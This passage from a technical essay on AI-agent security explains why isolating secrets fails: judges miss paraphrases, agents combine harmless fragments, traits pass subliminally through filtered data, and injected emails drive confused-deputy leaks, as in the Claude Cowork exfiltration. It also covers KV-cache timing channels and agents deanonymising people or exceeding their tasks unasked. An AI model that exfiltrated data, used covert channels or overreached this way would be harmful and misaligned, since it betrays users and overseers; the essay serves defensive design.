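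With the judge, the secret's safety therefore depends once more on a model behaving correctly, which isolation was meant to avoid. The judge can miss a paraphrase, or a fact that an agent spreads over several messages that each look harmless. Legitimate requests also failed more often with the judge. When the patient was willing to consent, the requested records arrived in only 32.7% of runs, compared with 61% or more under the other defences, mainly because the agent asked for consent less often. The tests did not cover prompt injection, although an attacker who can influence the proposed text can influence part of what the judge reads.

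A developer can combine the two methods. In the talk *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta*, Tsao, the security chief of the software company Notion, describes components that exchange only data of fixed types, followed by a "release judge" that strips out exact facts. Tsao reports that the system kept 83–100% of its usefulness in a limited set of tests, with no observed leaks.

A judge's mistakes add up over repeated attempts, just as yes/no answers do. In the shared-document attack, FlowSeal let through at least one sensitive item in 1.0% of runs. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

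## Working out a value that was never received

A judge that approves each release separately can give away a secret even if each approval is correct. Suppose a company lets a budgeting agent see department totals but not individual salaries. In March, the payroll system reports that five salaries total 500,000. In April, after one person joins, it reports that six salaries total 612,000. The agent subtracts and gets 112,000, the new employee's salary.

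No component gave the agent that number. A filter that searches its messages for "112,000" finds nothing, and a rule against totals for fewer than five people permits both reports. Labels don't help once the company has declassified the totals, because the agent may then combine them freely. The deduction depends on the background knowledge that one person joined and nobody else's pay changed. If a colleague got a raise of 5,000 in the same month, the agent's answer would be 5,000 too high.

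The test for noninterference detects the problem. If the new salary were 90,000, the April total would be 590,000, so the agent's input varies with the secret and its output can too. Rounding the totals to the nearest 10,000 helps only a little. The agent would receive 500,000 and 610,000 and could still place the salary between 100,000 and 120,000.

### When each agent holds a harmless part

The pieces can also come from different agents. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives the example of John, a shop's customer. One agent can match customer numbers to names, another has purchase records, and a third has insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can learn that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition. They can then infer that he is worried about his heart, though none of the agents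 has this in its data.

The researchers built 119 scenarios of this kind, some with a sensitive answer and some with a harmless one. Each defending agent could see its own table and what kind of data the others held, but not the contents of their tables. An adversary, played by the open model Qwen3-32B, questioned the defenders one at a time. The researchers gave the adversary a correct plan for which facts to collect, which a real attacker would first have to work out. The results therefore measure whether the defenders stop an adversary that already has such a plan.

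They compared six defences:

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step before answering | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Also consult a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8% / 76.4% | 33.7% / 67.3% | 75.9% / 64.4% |
| Also consult the list and earlier questions | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Also estimate what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
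| One agent votes several times, and any "no" blocks | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| All agents vote, and any "no" blocks | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

In each cell, the first figure is the share of sensitive scenarios in which the adversary failed to get the answer, and the second is the share of harmless scenarios in which the questioner succeeded.

When Qwen's defenders used plain step-by-step reasoning, the adversary succeeded in 68.9% of sensitive scenarios and 68.9% of harmless ones, so the defenders evidently did not distinguish between them. A scenario counts as blocked whenever the adversary fails, even if no defender refused to answer. The adversary's own mistakes therefore probably account for much of the 31.1% of sensitive scenarios that were blocked.

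Patil and colleagues favour the joint vote, which lets more harmless requests succeed than most of the other strong defences do. But it had the best average of the two rates only with Gemini. They also tested the defences on pairs of sensitive and harmless scenarios, and the best result was the joint vote with Gemini, which handled both scenarios correctly in 61.8% of pairs.

Two features of these defences would worry a developer who relies on isolation. All but the simplest start with a list of sensitive combinations, and in a real company nobody can write a complete one. The joint vote also pools the agents' records of questions and answers, so each defender sees the fragments the others have given out and may be able to work out the secret itself.

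### Limits on each step do not limit the whole

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls this problem aggregation inference and considers it unsolved in the general case. It cites an attack that succeeded in 71% of trials across 14 business scenarios by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking subtasks. The partial remedies it lists are to record which sources contributed to a result, forbid particular combinations, or track how each result depends on earlier ones. One monitor that tracks these dependencies raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93%.

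A developer might instead limit how many bits each agent's output reveals about its secret. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that a chain of agents, each passing its work to the next, can leak much more than the separate limits suggest. The data-processing inequality does not prevent this, because later agents add data. For example, the March total reveals nothing about the new employee's salary until another agent adds the April total. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* concludes that controls on individual steps address this kind of leak less than any other.

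An agent that can search the web also adds facts that the developer never supplied. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested how well agents can identify people in data without names. They gave each agent 1,000 anonymous film-rating histories that Netflix had published for a competition, along with a few ratings by one of these people, with some of the stars and dates slightly wrong. With two ratings, GPT-5 picked the right history 79.2% of the time. A matching program that specialists built for this task was right 56.0% or 60.2% of the time, depending on its settings. Claude 4.5 was right 53.3% of the time, and its results varied widely between samples. With eight ratings, every method was right at least 97% of the time.

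Ko and colleagues also gave a Gemini agent with web access 40 search histories from a set that AOL released in 2006, excluding histories in which people searched for their own names. The agent named ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public records. One in four is not a typical rate, because the researchers chose histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests. Naming the person behind a history also links them to any searches in it about illness, debt or divorce.

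Agents sometimes identify people without being asked to. In a test on constructed records, Claude 4.5 linked the data to the right person in 16 of 20 cases while doing an ordinary analysis task. An instruction to respect privacy reduced this linking but also made the agents worse at their tasks. The instruction changes only what an agent does with its inputs, which still contain enough information to identify the person.

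### Why no useful release is safe against all outside knowledge

In 1977, Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful release of statistics can meet a formal version of this standard.

In Dwork's example, a person's exact height is a secret. A database gives the average height of women of each nationality, and someone knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Someone with only that fact learns little about Gross's height, but anyone who also has the database can calculate it. This works even if Gross isn't in the database, so removing her record would not protect her.

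The proof extends this to every secret by using the outside knowledge as a coded message. Suppose a hospital publishes a report containing four digits that nobody could have predicted, 4271, and a patient's PIN is 3905. Someone who knows both adds them digit by digit, dropping any carry, and posts the result, 7176. Without the report, 7176 is equally consistent with every possible PIN. A reader of the report can subtract 4271 in the same way and recover 3905. If S is the PIN, X the report and Z the posted number, then:

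I(S;X) = 0 and I(S;Z) = 0, but I(S; X,Z) = H(S)

A useful release always contains something that can serve as the key to such a code, because readers learn things from it that they could not have predicted. Dwork shows that the method still works if the release contains errors, as long as readers get approximately the right answers. It fails only for useless releases, such as an empty page or pure noise.

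The theorem shows only that some damaging outside knowledge exists. In the proof, the source of that knowledge already knows the whole database, and a real attacker may never find such a source. A developer can also limit what a component knows by denying it web access and memory. But the theorem does rule out certifying that a useful input is safe no matter what else the component learns.

### What differential privacy promises instead

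Dwork therefore proposed a promise about the effect of taking part. Let K be a program that answers questions about a database, partly at random. It satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's data, and any set R of possible answers:

P(K(D₁) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε · P(K(D₂) ∈ R)

With ε = 0.1, no outcome becomes more than about 10.5% likelier because a particular person is in the database. If an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to cover Terry Gross, her presence in it hardly affects the decision. The insurer could still work out her height, but could do so just as well without her data. Noninterference is stricter. At ε = 0, each answer would have to be equally likely whichever database was used, so no one could learn anything about the database from the answers.

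To keep the promise, the program adds random noise to each answer, in proportion to the most that one person's data could change it. If no salary exceeds 200,000, one person can change a payroll total by up to 200,000. With ε = 1, the noise in a single total is typically about that size, which hides a new salary of 112,000 but also makes a total of 612,000 too inaccurate for budgeting. For a company with 60,000 employees and a payroll of 6 billion, the same noise would hardly matter. If the program releases two monthly totals, each needs about twice the noise, because most employees affect both.

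Differential privacy therefore suits agents that study large groups. It is of little use to the clinic's booking agent, which needs facts about one patient, because noise that hides her data also hides those facts.

### What the weights contribute

A component without web access still has outside knowledge, because its weights store some of its training data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) distinguishes memorisation, in which the weights give a particular training text a very high probability, from extraction, in which someone gets the model to reproduce that text. A common test gives the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a training text and checks whether it outputs the next 50.

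Models can memorise a great deal. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering two whole novels almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) found that all six of the small open Pythia models it tested could repeat personal details from their training text. Larger models did so more often, and models halfway through training did so about as much as finished ones.

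Some of this apparent memory may be guesswork. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, gave three multilingual models the text that came just before an email address or phone number in their training data. The largest model produced the right email address in 1.08% of cases and the right phone number in 0.23%. In most of the correct cases, the prompt already contained nearly all of the answer, such as a person's name and employer, or a fax number one digit away from the phone number. When the researchers counted only prompts that had little overlap with the answer, the success rate fell almost to zero in all 32 languages.

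These models are much weaker than current ones, so the result does not show that a leading model has memorised no addresses. The two sets of findings are also compatible. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work that links memorisation to repetition, and a famous novel appears in training data many times, while a private phone number may appear only once.

That finding is reassuring if the concern is memorised data, but not if a system relies on isolation to keep a value secret. A model that has never seen Anna Berg's email address can still guess it from her name and employer, which are permitted inputs, by writing anna.berg@ followed by the employer's domain. A random key can't be inferred this way. If the payment service generates a new key after the model's training has ended, the weights cannot contain it, and the model has no other information that would help it guess the key.

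### General knowledge and a particular patient

A model's weights can help reveal a secret even if they contain nothing about the person concerned. Any model's weights encode the general information that people with diabetes watch their sugar intake and keep insulin cold. If the model also receives a hotel guest's request for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, it can infer that the guest has diabetes.

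*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often assistants leave such clues. An assistant had a user's stored history, including three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as an illness, a religion or money trouble. It then answered a routine message about a hotel, a journey or a meal. A separate model read only the message and the reply, and guessed the attribute. The researchers kept only tasks that the assistant could complete without the sensitive records. They also repeated each task with those records removed and subtracted the guesser's success rate in those runs.

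| Assistant, told to protect privacy | Names the attribute | First guess is right | One of three guesses is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 21.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4% | 37.4% |

Without the privacy instruction, the rates for three guesses ranged from 19.4% to 61.3%. The instruction helped every model and lowered task completion by less than three percentage points. It was much more effective at removing the name of a condition than at removing the clues to it.

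The figures overstate the risk from a single reply, because Huang and colleagues sampled five replies to each message and counted a leak if any of them revealed the attribute. Their list of telltale words is also short. They count a reply that mentions carrying insulin on a flight as a clue to diabetes rather than as naming it, although most readers would see no difference. Other clues are subtler, such as a request for no garlic or onion from someone with irritable bowel syndrome.

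The assistant often doesn't need to leave the clue. For example, it could ask whether the room has a fridge without mentioning medicine. But *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) warns that such inferences can accumulate over repeated conversations, and that neither redaction nor differential privacy fully prevents them.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Researchers have found information in data where no reader could see any clue. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, describe the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who in 2025 named the effect subliminal learning. It has four steps:

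1. The researchers tell a model, called the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers.
3. A filter removes any answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists and ask it for its favourite animal.

The student often answers "owl", although it has read only numbers. The same method can also pass on harmful behaviour.

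The effect appears most reliably if the teacher and student start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. A simplified version for squared error takes a few lines. Let θ be the weights of the shared base model, and suppose training has moved the teacher a small distance δ away from them. On a given input, the outputs of the teacher and the base model differ by about Jδ, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. One small training step, of size η, moves the student by ηJᵀJδ to reduce that difference. The part of this movement that points towards the teacher has the sign of:

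δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about. If the student starts from different weights, its own J replaces Jᵀ, and the result may not be a square.

In most follow-up experiments, the teacher gets its preference from a prompt, so its weights are the same as the base model's. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the prompt acts largely like a single vector added to the teacher's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Different models represent the same idea with different vectors, which would explain why preferences rarely pass between them.

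The effect is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it depends on the training method. LoRA trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. With open models, the effect peaked when this addition was of moderate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Changing the system prompt after training also mostly removed the effect. In one set-up, a student named wolves in 50.4% of answers under its training prompt but in 12.9% with no prompt, close to the 8.9% of an untrained model.

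A shared base model is not always necessary, however. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports that other researchers have passed traits between different models with a wider range of questions. Traits can also pass between models if someone selects existing training examples that happen to fit the trait.

### What a filter cannot establish

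Data can carry a trait even when a student trained on it doesn't pick the trait up. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt that would make a set of filtered number lists most likely. In 18 of 20 attempts on lists from four teachers, they recovered a prompt that named the right animal. The method also worked on lists from which a student had learned nothing. When they instead had GPT-5.4 mini read examples and propose prompts, it never named the animal in 20 attempts. A filter that relies on a capable model reading the text would presumably miss the trait too.

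Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, tried to remove such traces by banning the characters that carried them. A model told to love slugs wrote 8 as the second digit slightly too often. When they banned 8 in that position, the model wrote too many 3s as the third digit, and when they banned those, it wrote too many 8s as the third digit. Across two small models, 16 traits and six formats, a ban produced a new trace in 102 of 192 combinations, and in none of 24 runs with neutral prompts. When they banned all digits, a model told to love snails wrote the word "Snail".

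The broadest ban cut what a student learned to a quarter of its previous level, although the teachers' outputs remained 81% as distinguishable as before. Teachers that got their preference through training produced no such chain of traces.

A favourite animal is a much smaller secret than a password, and these experiments do not show that a password can pass through filtered training data. But the models in earlier experiments that leaked a four-digit number through unrelated answers left the same kind of trace. The proof behind isolation requires an input that is statistically independent of the secret, whereas a filter checks only whether a text contains something recognisable. Suppose a neutral model writes 8 in a certain place 10% of the time, and a secret raises this to 11%. No single list would look odd, but in 10,000 numbers an observer would expect 1,100 eights instead of 1,000, and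 chance alone usually moves the count by only about 30.

A developer can get closer to independence by controlling how the text is produced. If the clinic's records subagent writes a message and a filter deletes the word "epilepsy", the remaining wording may still depend on everything the subagent read. The harness can instead pass three fixed fields (the address, the time and whether the patient needs a car) to a model that has read nothing else, and that model can write the message. By the data-processing inequality, the message can then reveal no more about her diagnosis than the three fields and the model's general knowledge together.

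## Causing a disclosure without holding the value

A model that has read only an address, a time and a transport need can't write "epilepsy" except by guessing. It may still be able to have the diagnosis sent to a stranger. Suppose the clinic keeps patient files behind handles, and a receptionist asks its planning model to send the patient's file to Dr Lind. The address book lists two people of that name: her neurologist, and a dentist she has never met. The model picks the dentist:

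```
send_email(to="Dr K. Lind, dentist", attachment=#file_0)
```

The harness replaces #file_0 with the file, and the mail tool sends it. The model never received the diagnosis, but it caused the diagnosis to leave the clinic.

Let S be the diagnosis, O the model's request and E the email that the dentist opens. The request reads the same whatever the diagnosis is, but the email contains the whole file:

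I(S;O) = 0, but I(S;E) = H(S)

This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, which limits what a component can put into its own output. The email depends on both the request and the file, which reaches the mail tool by another route. Withholding a value from a component therefore prevents the component from outputting it, but the component may still be able to cause its release.

An attacker can use the same route. If the planning model reads an email in which an outsider asks for the file, it can have the file sent without seeing the diagnosis. Kenney and colleagues, who tested a credential vault, rated the threat from indirect prompt injection at 25 points without the vault and still 12 with it, because such an attack targets the agent's choice of action and doesn't need the secret.

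### Hardy's compiler

Programmers met this problem long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive the debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file called STAT, in a system directory called SYSX, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

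The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the records. The customer had no right to access the file but could cause the overwrite just by knowing its name.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler was supposed to use the customer's permissions for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, but it had no way to specify which permissions to use for each. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler its extra permission.

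The obvious patches don't work well. The compiler can't block output to other directories, because customers have good reasons to write there. It could reject the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, and soon found applications that needed more than two.

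Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A customer without permission to write to BILL would have no capability for it, and so couldn't make the compiler write there.

### The planner and the mail tool

| At Tymshare | At the clinic |
|---|---|
| A customer who knows the name BILL | A planning model that holds the handle #file_0 |
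| The compiler | The harness and mail tool |
| Permission to write anywhere in SYSX | Permission to read any stored file and email anyone |
| The billing records | The patient's file |
| The compiler overwrites the records | The mail tool sends the file to the wrong person |

Hiding the file's contents from the planning model doesn't prevent this, since Tymshare's customer didn't have to read the billing records either. A handle that works like a file name lets its holder use everything the tool can access.

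The agent as a whole can also be the deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the attack with a list R of who may access what. A confused deputy occurs when an agent uses its own permissions to access a resource for a user who has no right to it:

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R

For example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work there. If the agent runs the query, it lets the employee use its access.

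*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case with more steps. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The subagent's tool then makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service can verify the credential but can't detect that a stranger's email caused the payment.

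The same work lists three ways in which agents differ from Hardy's compiler. Their decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt, authority passes through a chain of people and programs, and the harmful request arrives inside a document instead of as an explicit command. The last difference makes capabilities less effective. The clinic's planning model must be able to email files to many doctors, so it would hold valid capabilities for both Dr Linds, and a sentence in an email could influence which capability it used.

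*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor that looks only at permissions, and ignores what data leaves and how much, can't prevent a leak to an authorized destination that outsiders can observe. Giving each subtask only the permissions it needs can still stop data from going to unauthorized destinations.

### The Claude Cowork incident

The attack on Claude Cowork sent the stolen files to such a destination, Anthropic's own API, where the attacker had an account. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (14 January 2026), Willison credited the security firm Prompt Armor with the discovery. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote.

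Claude was allowed to read these files. Withholding their contents from it probably wouldn't have helped, because a command that uploads a file needs only the file's name.

The API runs the model for Cowork, but it also stores files for anyone who has an account. Anthropic used to treat the approved list as a filter on destinations, and now prefers to see each entry as a "capability grant" that covers every function the host offers. A host's name also doesn't identify who receives the data, so any site where strangers can open accounts, such as a code repository or a file-sharing service, presents the same problem.

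Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine. The proxy intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests carrying that machine's own session token, so it rejects the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch content on the agent's behalf. Anthropic put the proxy there because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

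The fix narrows the permitted destination from a host to an account. An injected instruction might still cause an upload, but not with a key the attacker supplied. The fix covers only this host, so every other entry on the list needs its own analysis.

### Two checks on every request

FIDES's labels let a policy engine ask two questions before the mail tool runs. May these recipients read this data? Did the request arise only from trusted input? If a tool call sends data d to a set of recipients, the recipient check requires:

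recipients ⊆ permitted readers of d

The trust check requires that the model had read nothing untrusted when it chose the call. The four possible cases at the clinic show what each check permits:

| What happens | Recipient check alone | Trust check alone | Either is enough | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The receptionist asks, and the file goes to the neurologist | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
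| The receptionist asks, and the model picks the dentist | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| A stranger's email asks, and the file goes to the neurologist | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| A stranger's email asks, and the file goes to the stranger | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The recipient check alone doesn't stop prompt injection, but it limits the damage because an attacker can make the clinic send unwanted emails only to people allowed to read them. The trust check stops the attacker from triggering anything, but it lets the file go to the dentist. It relies on the assumption that a release from a trusted context is intentional, which is reasonable when the user wrote the instruction but much less so when a model confuses two people with the same name.

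The assumption also fails if someone has deceived the user. FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted, so its trust check would have accepted the prompt that an Anthropic employee pasted into Claude Code in the company's February exercise. A recipient check could have stopped the credentials from going to an outside address.

In their tests of FIDES, Costa and colleagues chose a rule for each tool. Emails and chat messages had to pass only one of the two checks. Payments, password changes and file sharing required a trusted context, whoever the recipient was. Only the tool that adds people to an existing calendar event had to pass both. The recipient check also blocked messages containing untrusted links, because a link can carry data to whoever runs the site.

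FIDES can require that the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient come from trusted input, while letting the body contain text from anywhere. The planning model can then send a summary of emails it has never read. The sender of one of those emails could spoil the summary, for instance by getting the quarantined model to leave it blank, but couldn't change who receives it.

Both checks depend on what the developer counts as a recipient. In the Cowork incident, a check on the host passes and a check on the account fails.

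### Robust declassification

The clinic sometimes has to release a file to someone who isn't yet on the list of readers, such as a new specialist. This is declassification, and noninterference forbids it. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, from 2006, develop a weaker requirement that Zdancewic and Myers had introduced earlier. Declassification is robust if attackers can affect neither what the system releases nor whether it releases anything. They give a short example, in which z is secret and y is public:

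```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

An attacker who can change x controls whether the release happens, and one who can copy a different secret into z controls which secret is released. If attackers can change neither x nor z, the declassification is robust. At the clinic, x is the decision to send and z is the file the handle refers to.

Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, describe the property by comparing attacks: if one attack can't reveal a secret, no other attack will. Let view(a, s) be everything the attacker sees after attack a when the secret is s. Then for any two attacks a and a′ and any two secrets s and s′:

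if view(a, s) = view(a, s′), then view(a′, s) = view(a′, s′)

Doing nothing is one of the possible attacks, so a developer can examine what the system releases when nobody interferes instead of working through every possible attack.

On its own, the trust check enforces a form of robustness, but Myers and colleagues stress that robustness does not guarantee that a release is secure. When the model sends the file to the dentist, the release is robust because no attacker influenced it, but it is still wrong.

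Robustness can also be too strict. A password checker has to reveal whether a guess is right, and strangers choose the guesses. Systems allow this through endorsement, which means deliberately treating some untrusted data as trusted. This weakens the protection because endorsed data may influence later releases, as *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) notes.

Cecchetti and colleagues show that it is dangerous to endorse data, or treat it as trusted, when the person who supplied it couldn't read it. In their example of a sealed-bid auction, Alice submits a bid that Bob can't read but can compute with. Bob submits "Alice's bid plus one", and the auctioneer endorses this as though Bob had chosen the number himself. Bob always wins at the lowest possible price without learning Alice's bid in advance. He uses her bid the way the planning model uses a handle. The paper's remedy is to endorse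 data only if the person who supplied it could have read it.

### Legitimate requests that fail both checks

Suppose the patient writes from a new email address and asks the clinic to send her file to a specialist she has just found. Both checks fail because the email is untrusted and the specialist isn't on the list, so the policy engine can't distinguish her request from the stranger's.

Many banking tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES's policies block the payment the file requests. With OpenAI's o1, enforcing these policies lowered FIDES's task completion rate from 78.8% to 56.2% in banking and from 79.0% to 54.3% in Slack.

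Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, call this comparison unfair to the checks. Unprotected agents score well because the benchmark lets them act freely, whereas real products ask the user before any consequential action. The researchers therefore counted approvals. They ran AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini, and also tested their own design, Prudentia, which tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them:

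| Agent | Approvals needed for the tasks it completed | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, asking only when a check fails | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a source instead of each action. If an email lists ten errands, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. An instruction hidden in that email would then count as trusted too, so the single decision carries more risk. Kolluri and colleagues left out the equivalent for secrets, a blanket permission to release them, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests a middle course, in which an approval also covers later calls that fall within the same decision, but calls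 doing this safely an open challenge.

### Whether people can fill the gap

The counts are based on the assumption that a user asked for approval will allow legitimate requests and stop the rest. Users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of its requests, and Anthropic says that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. This approval fatigue appeared within weeks. A sandbox removed the need for 84% of the requests.

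The 93% figure doesn't measure how often people make mistakes, because perfectly careful users would approve 93% of the requests if that many were harmless. A better measure would be how often people approve requests they should have refused.

Yan (2026) studied a similar case in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 94.1% of the required actions and 96 of the 238 requests (40.3%) that went beyond the task. Of the requests beyond the task, they most often approved a harmless phone call to the airport, and without it the rate falls to about 32%. Twelve of the 34 let the agent read private messages.

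Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the agent asked about actions beyond the task, they approved 66.8% of those actions. Asking about every action blocked about 20 percentage points more of this overreach than their rules did. The reason isn't clear, and Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment.

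The study's participants had nothing real at stake, and many of the extra actions, such as buying travel insurance, could seem helpful. They also saw an accurate description of each action, which an attacker would try to keep them from seeing. Anthropic adds that most office workers lack the expertise to approve a shell command, so it gave Cowork fixed limits instead of relying on their judgment.

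Approval also has to come before the action. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let code from a downloaded project run before the user had said whether to trust the folder.

Kolluri and colleagues suggest helping people judge requests by showing the data's labels and origin in each one, since an attacker can't alter the labels. "Send #file_0 to Dr K. Lind?" gives the receptionist almost nothing to judge by. If the request also says that Dr K. Lind isn't allowed to read the file, the receptionist has a reason to check the name.

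## Leaks through shared caches and hardware

A policy engine can check only the data that a component sends, but components that run on the same machines also affect each other's speed. Suppose the clinic's records subagent and booking agent use the same model service. If the booking agent sends a prompt and the reply starts unusually fast, that may be enough to show what the records subagent sent a minute earlier. Labels and filters would have nothing to inspect, because no message passed between the two.

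### Side channels and covert channels

A side channel is an unintended physical or timing effect that lets an observer learn about data, such as the traces the records subagent leaves in a shared cache just by doing its job. In a covert channel, two components deliberately use such an effect to communicate. For example, an attacker who controls the subagent could make it load the machine in a pattern that encodes the diagnosis. Lampson described a similar channel in 1973.

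Two components cooperating over a covert channel can use a fainter signal than the observer of a side channel can, because they can repeat each bit until the noise averages out. The observer gets only what the victim happens to leak. Suppose each reading is right 53.5% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. The majority of about 1,100 independent readings is then right 99% of the time. A defence that makes a side channel too weak to exploit may therefore only slow a covert channel down.

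It also matters who times the replies. If the booking agent, which is the isolated component, works out the diagnosis from the delays, then those delays are part of its input. They depend on the diagnosis, so the data-processing inequality no longer guarantees zero leakage. If another customer of the model service works it out the same way, the diagnosis has still leaked, but the booking agent played no part and the claim about it remains true.

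A model reads only its context window, so it can't time anything itself, but an agent can if its code can call a model service and read a clock. Sun and Xiao (2026) point out in *Isonomy* that agents send requests without review, so an injected instruction could make an agent probe for other requests on the same account while it handles private data.

### Why a repeated prompt gets a faster reply

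A model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word. For each token, it computes numbers called keys and values, which depend on that token and all the tokens before it. If two prompts begin with the same 2,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are the same and can be shared, but none can be shared from the first differing token onward.

A prefix cache stores these results. When a later prompt begins the same way (a hit), the service skips the work it has already done, and the reply starts sooner. When no stored text matches (a miss), the service processes the whole prompt. Agents benefit greatly because each call repeats the same instructions and tool list, along with the conversation so far.

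vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, stores the results in blocks of 16 tokens by default. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, describes how such programs look up a block. They use a hash, a short code computed from the block's tokens and the hash of the block before it:

h₀ = H(tokens₀), and hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokensⱼ)

The formula doesn't include who sent the text. If two customers share the cache, one can get a fast reply because of something the other sent.

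In Addagada's simulation, a reply starts after 5 ms on a cache hit and 50 ms on a miss. Suppose the clinic's prompts begin with a standard form that includes a patient's name and diagnosis, and an observer who knows the form sends it with a guessed name and diagnosis. If the reply starts after 5 ms, someone has recently sent exactly that text. If it takes 50 ms, nobody has, or the cache has already dropped it. The observer doesn't learn who sent the text, and he can't read anything he didn't guess.

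How much the observer can learn this way depends on what he already knows. Addagada estimates that reconstructing an unknown 16-token block means searching about 10⁸³ possibilities. If the observer knows everything except an eight-digit account number, only 10⁸ possibilities remain, and he can confirm one particular number with a single request. Larger blocks therefore protect free text but not a form whose only unknown is a name or a diagnosis. An observer with a list of known patients could check which of them the clinic had dealt with recently. Addagada also reports that InputSnatch, an earlier attack that fills in such forms field by field, recovered diseases with 62% success and descriptions of symptoms with 13.5%.

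The observer learns nothing by repeating a guess soon after making it, because his own first request put the guess into the cache and he gets a hit regardless of what the clinic sent.

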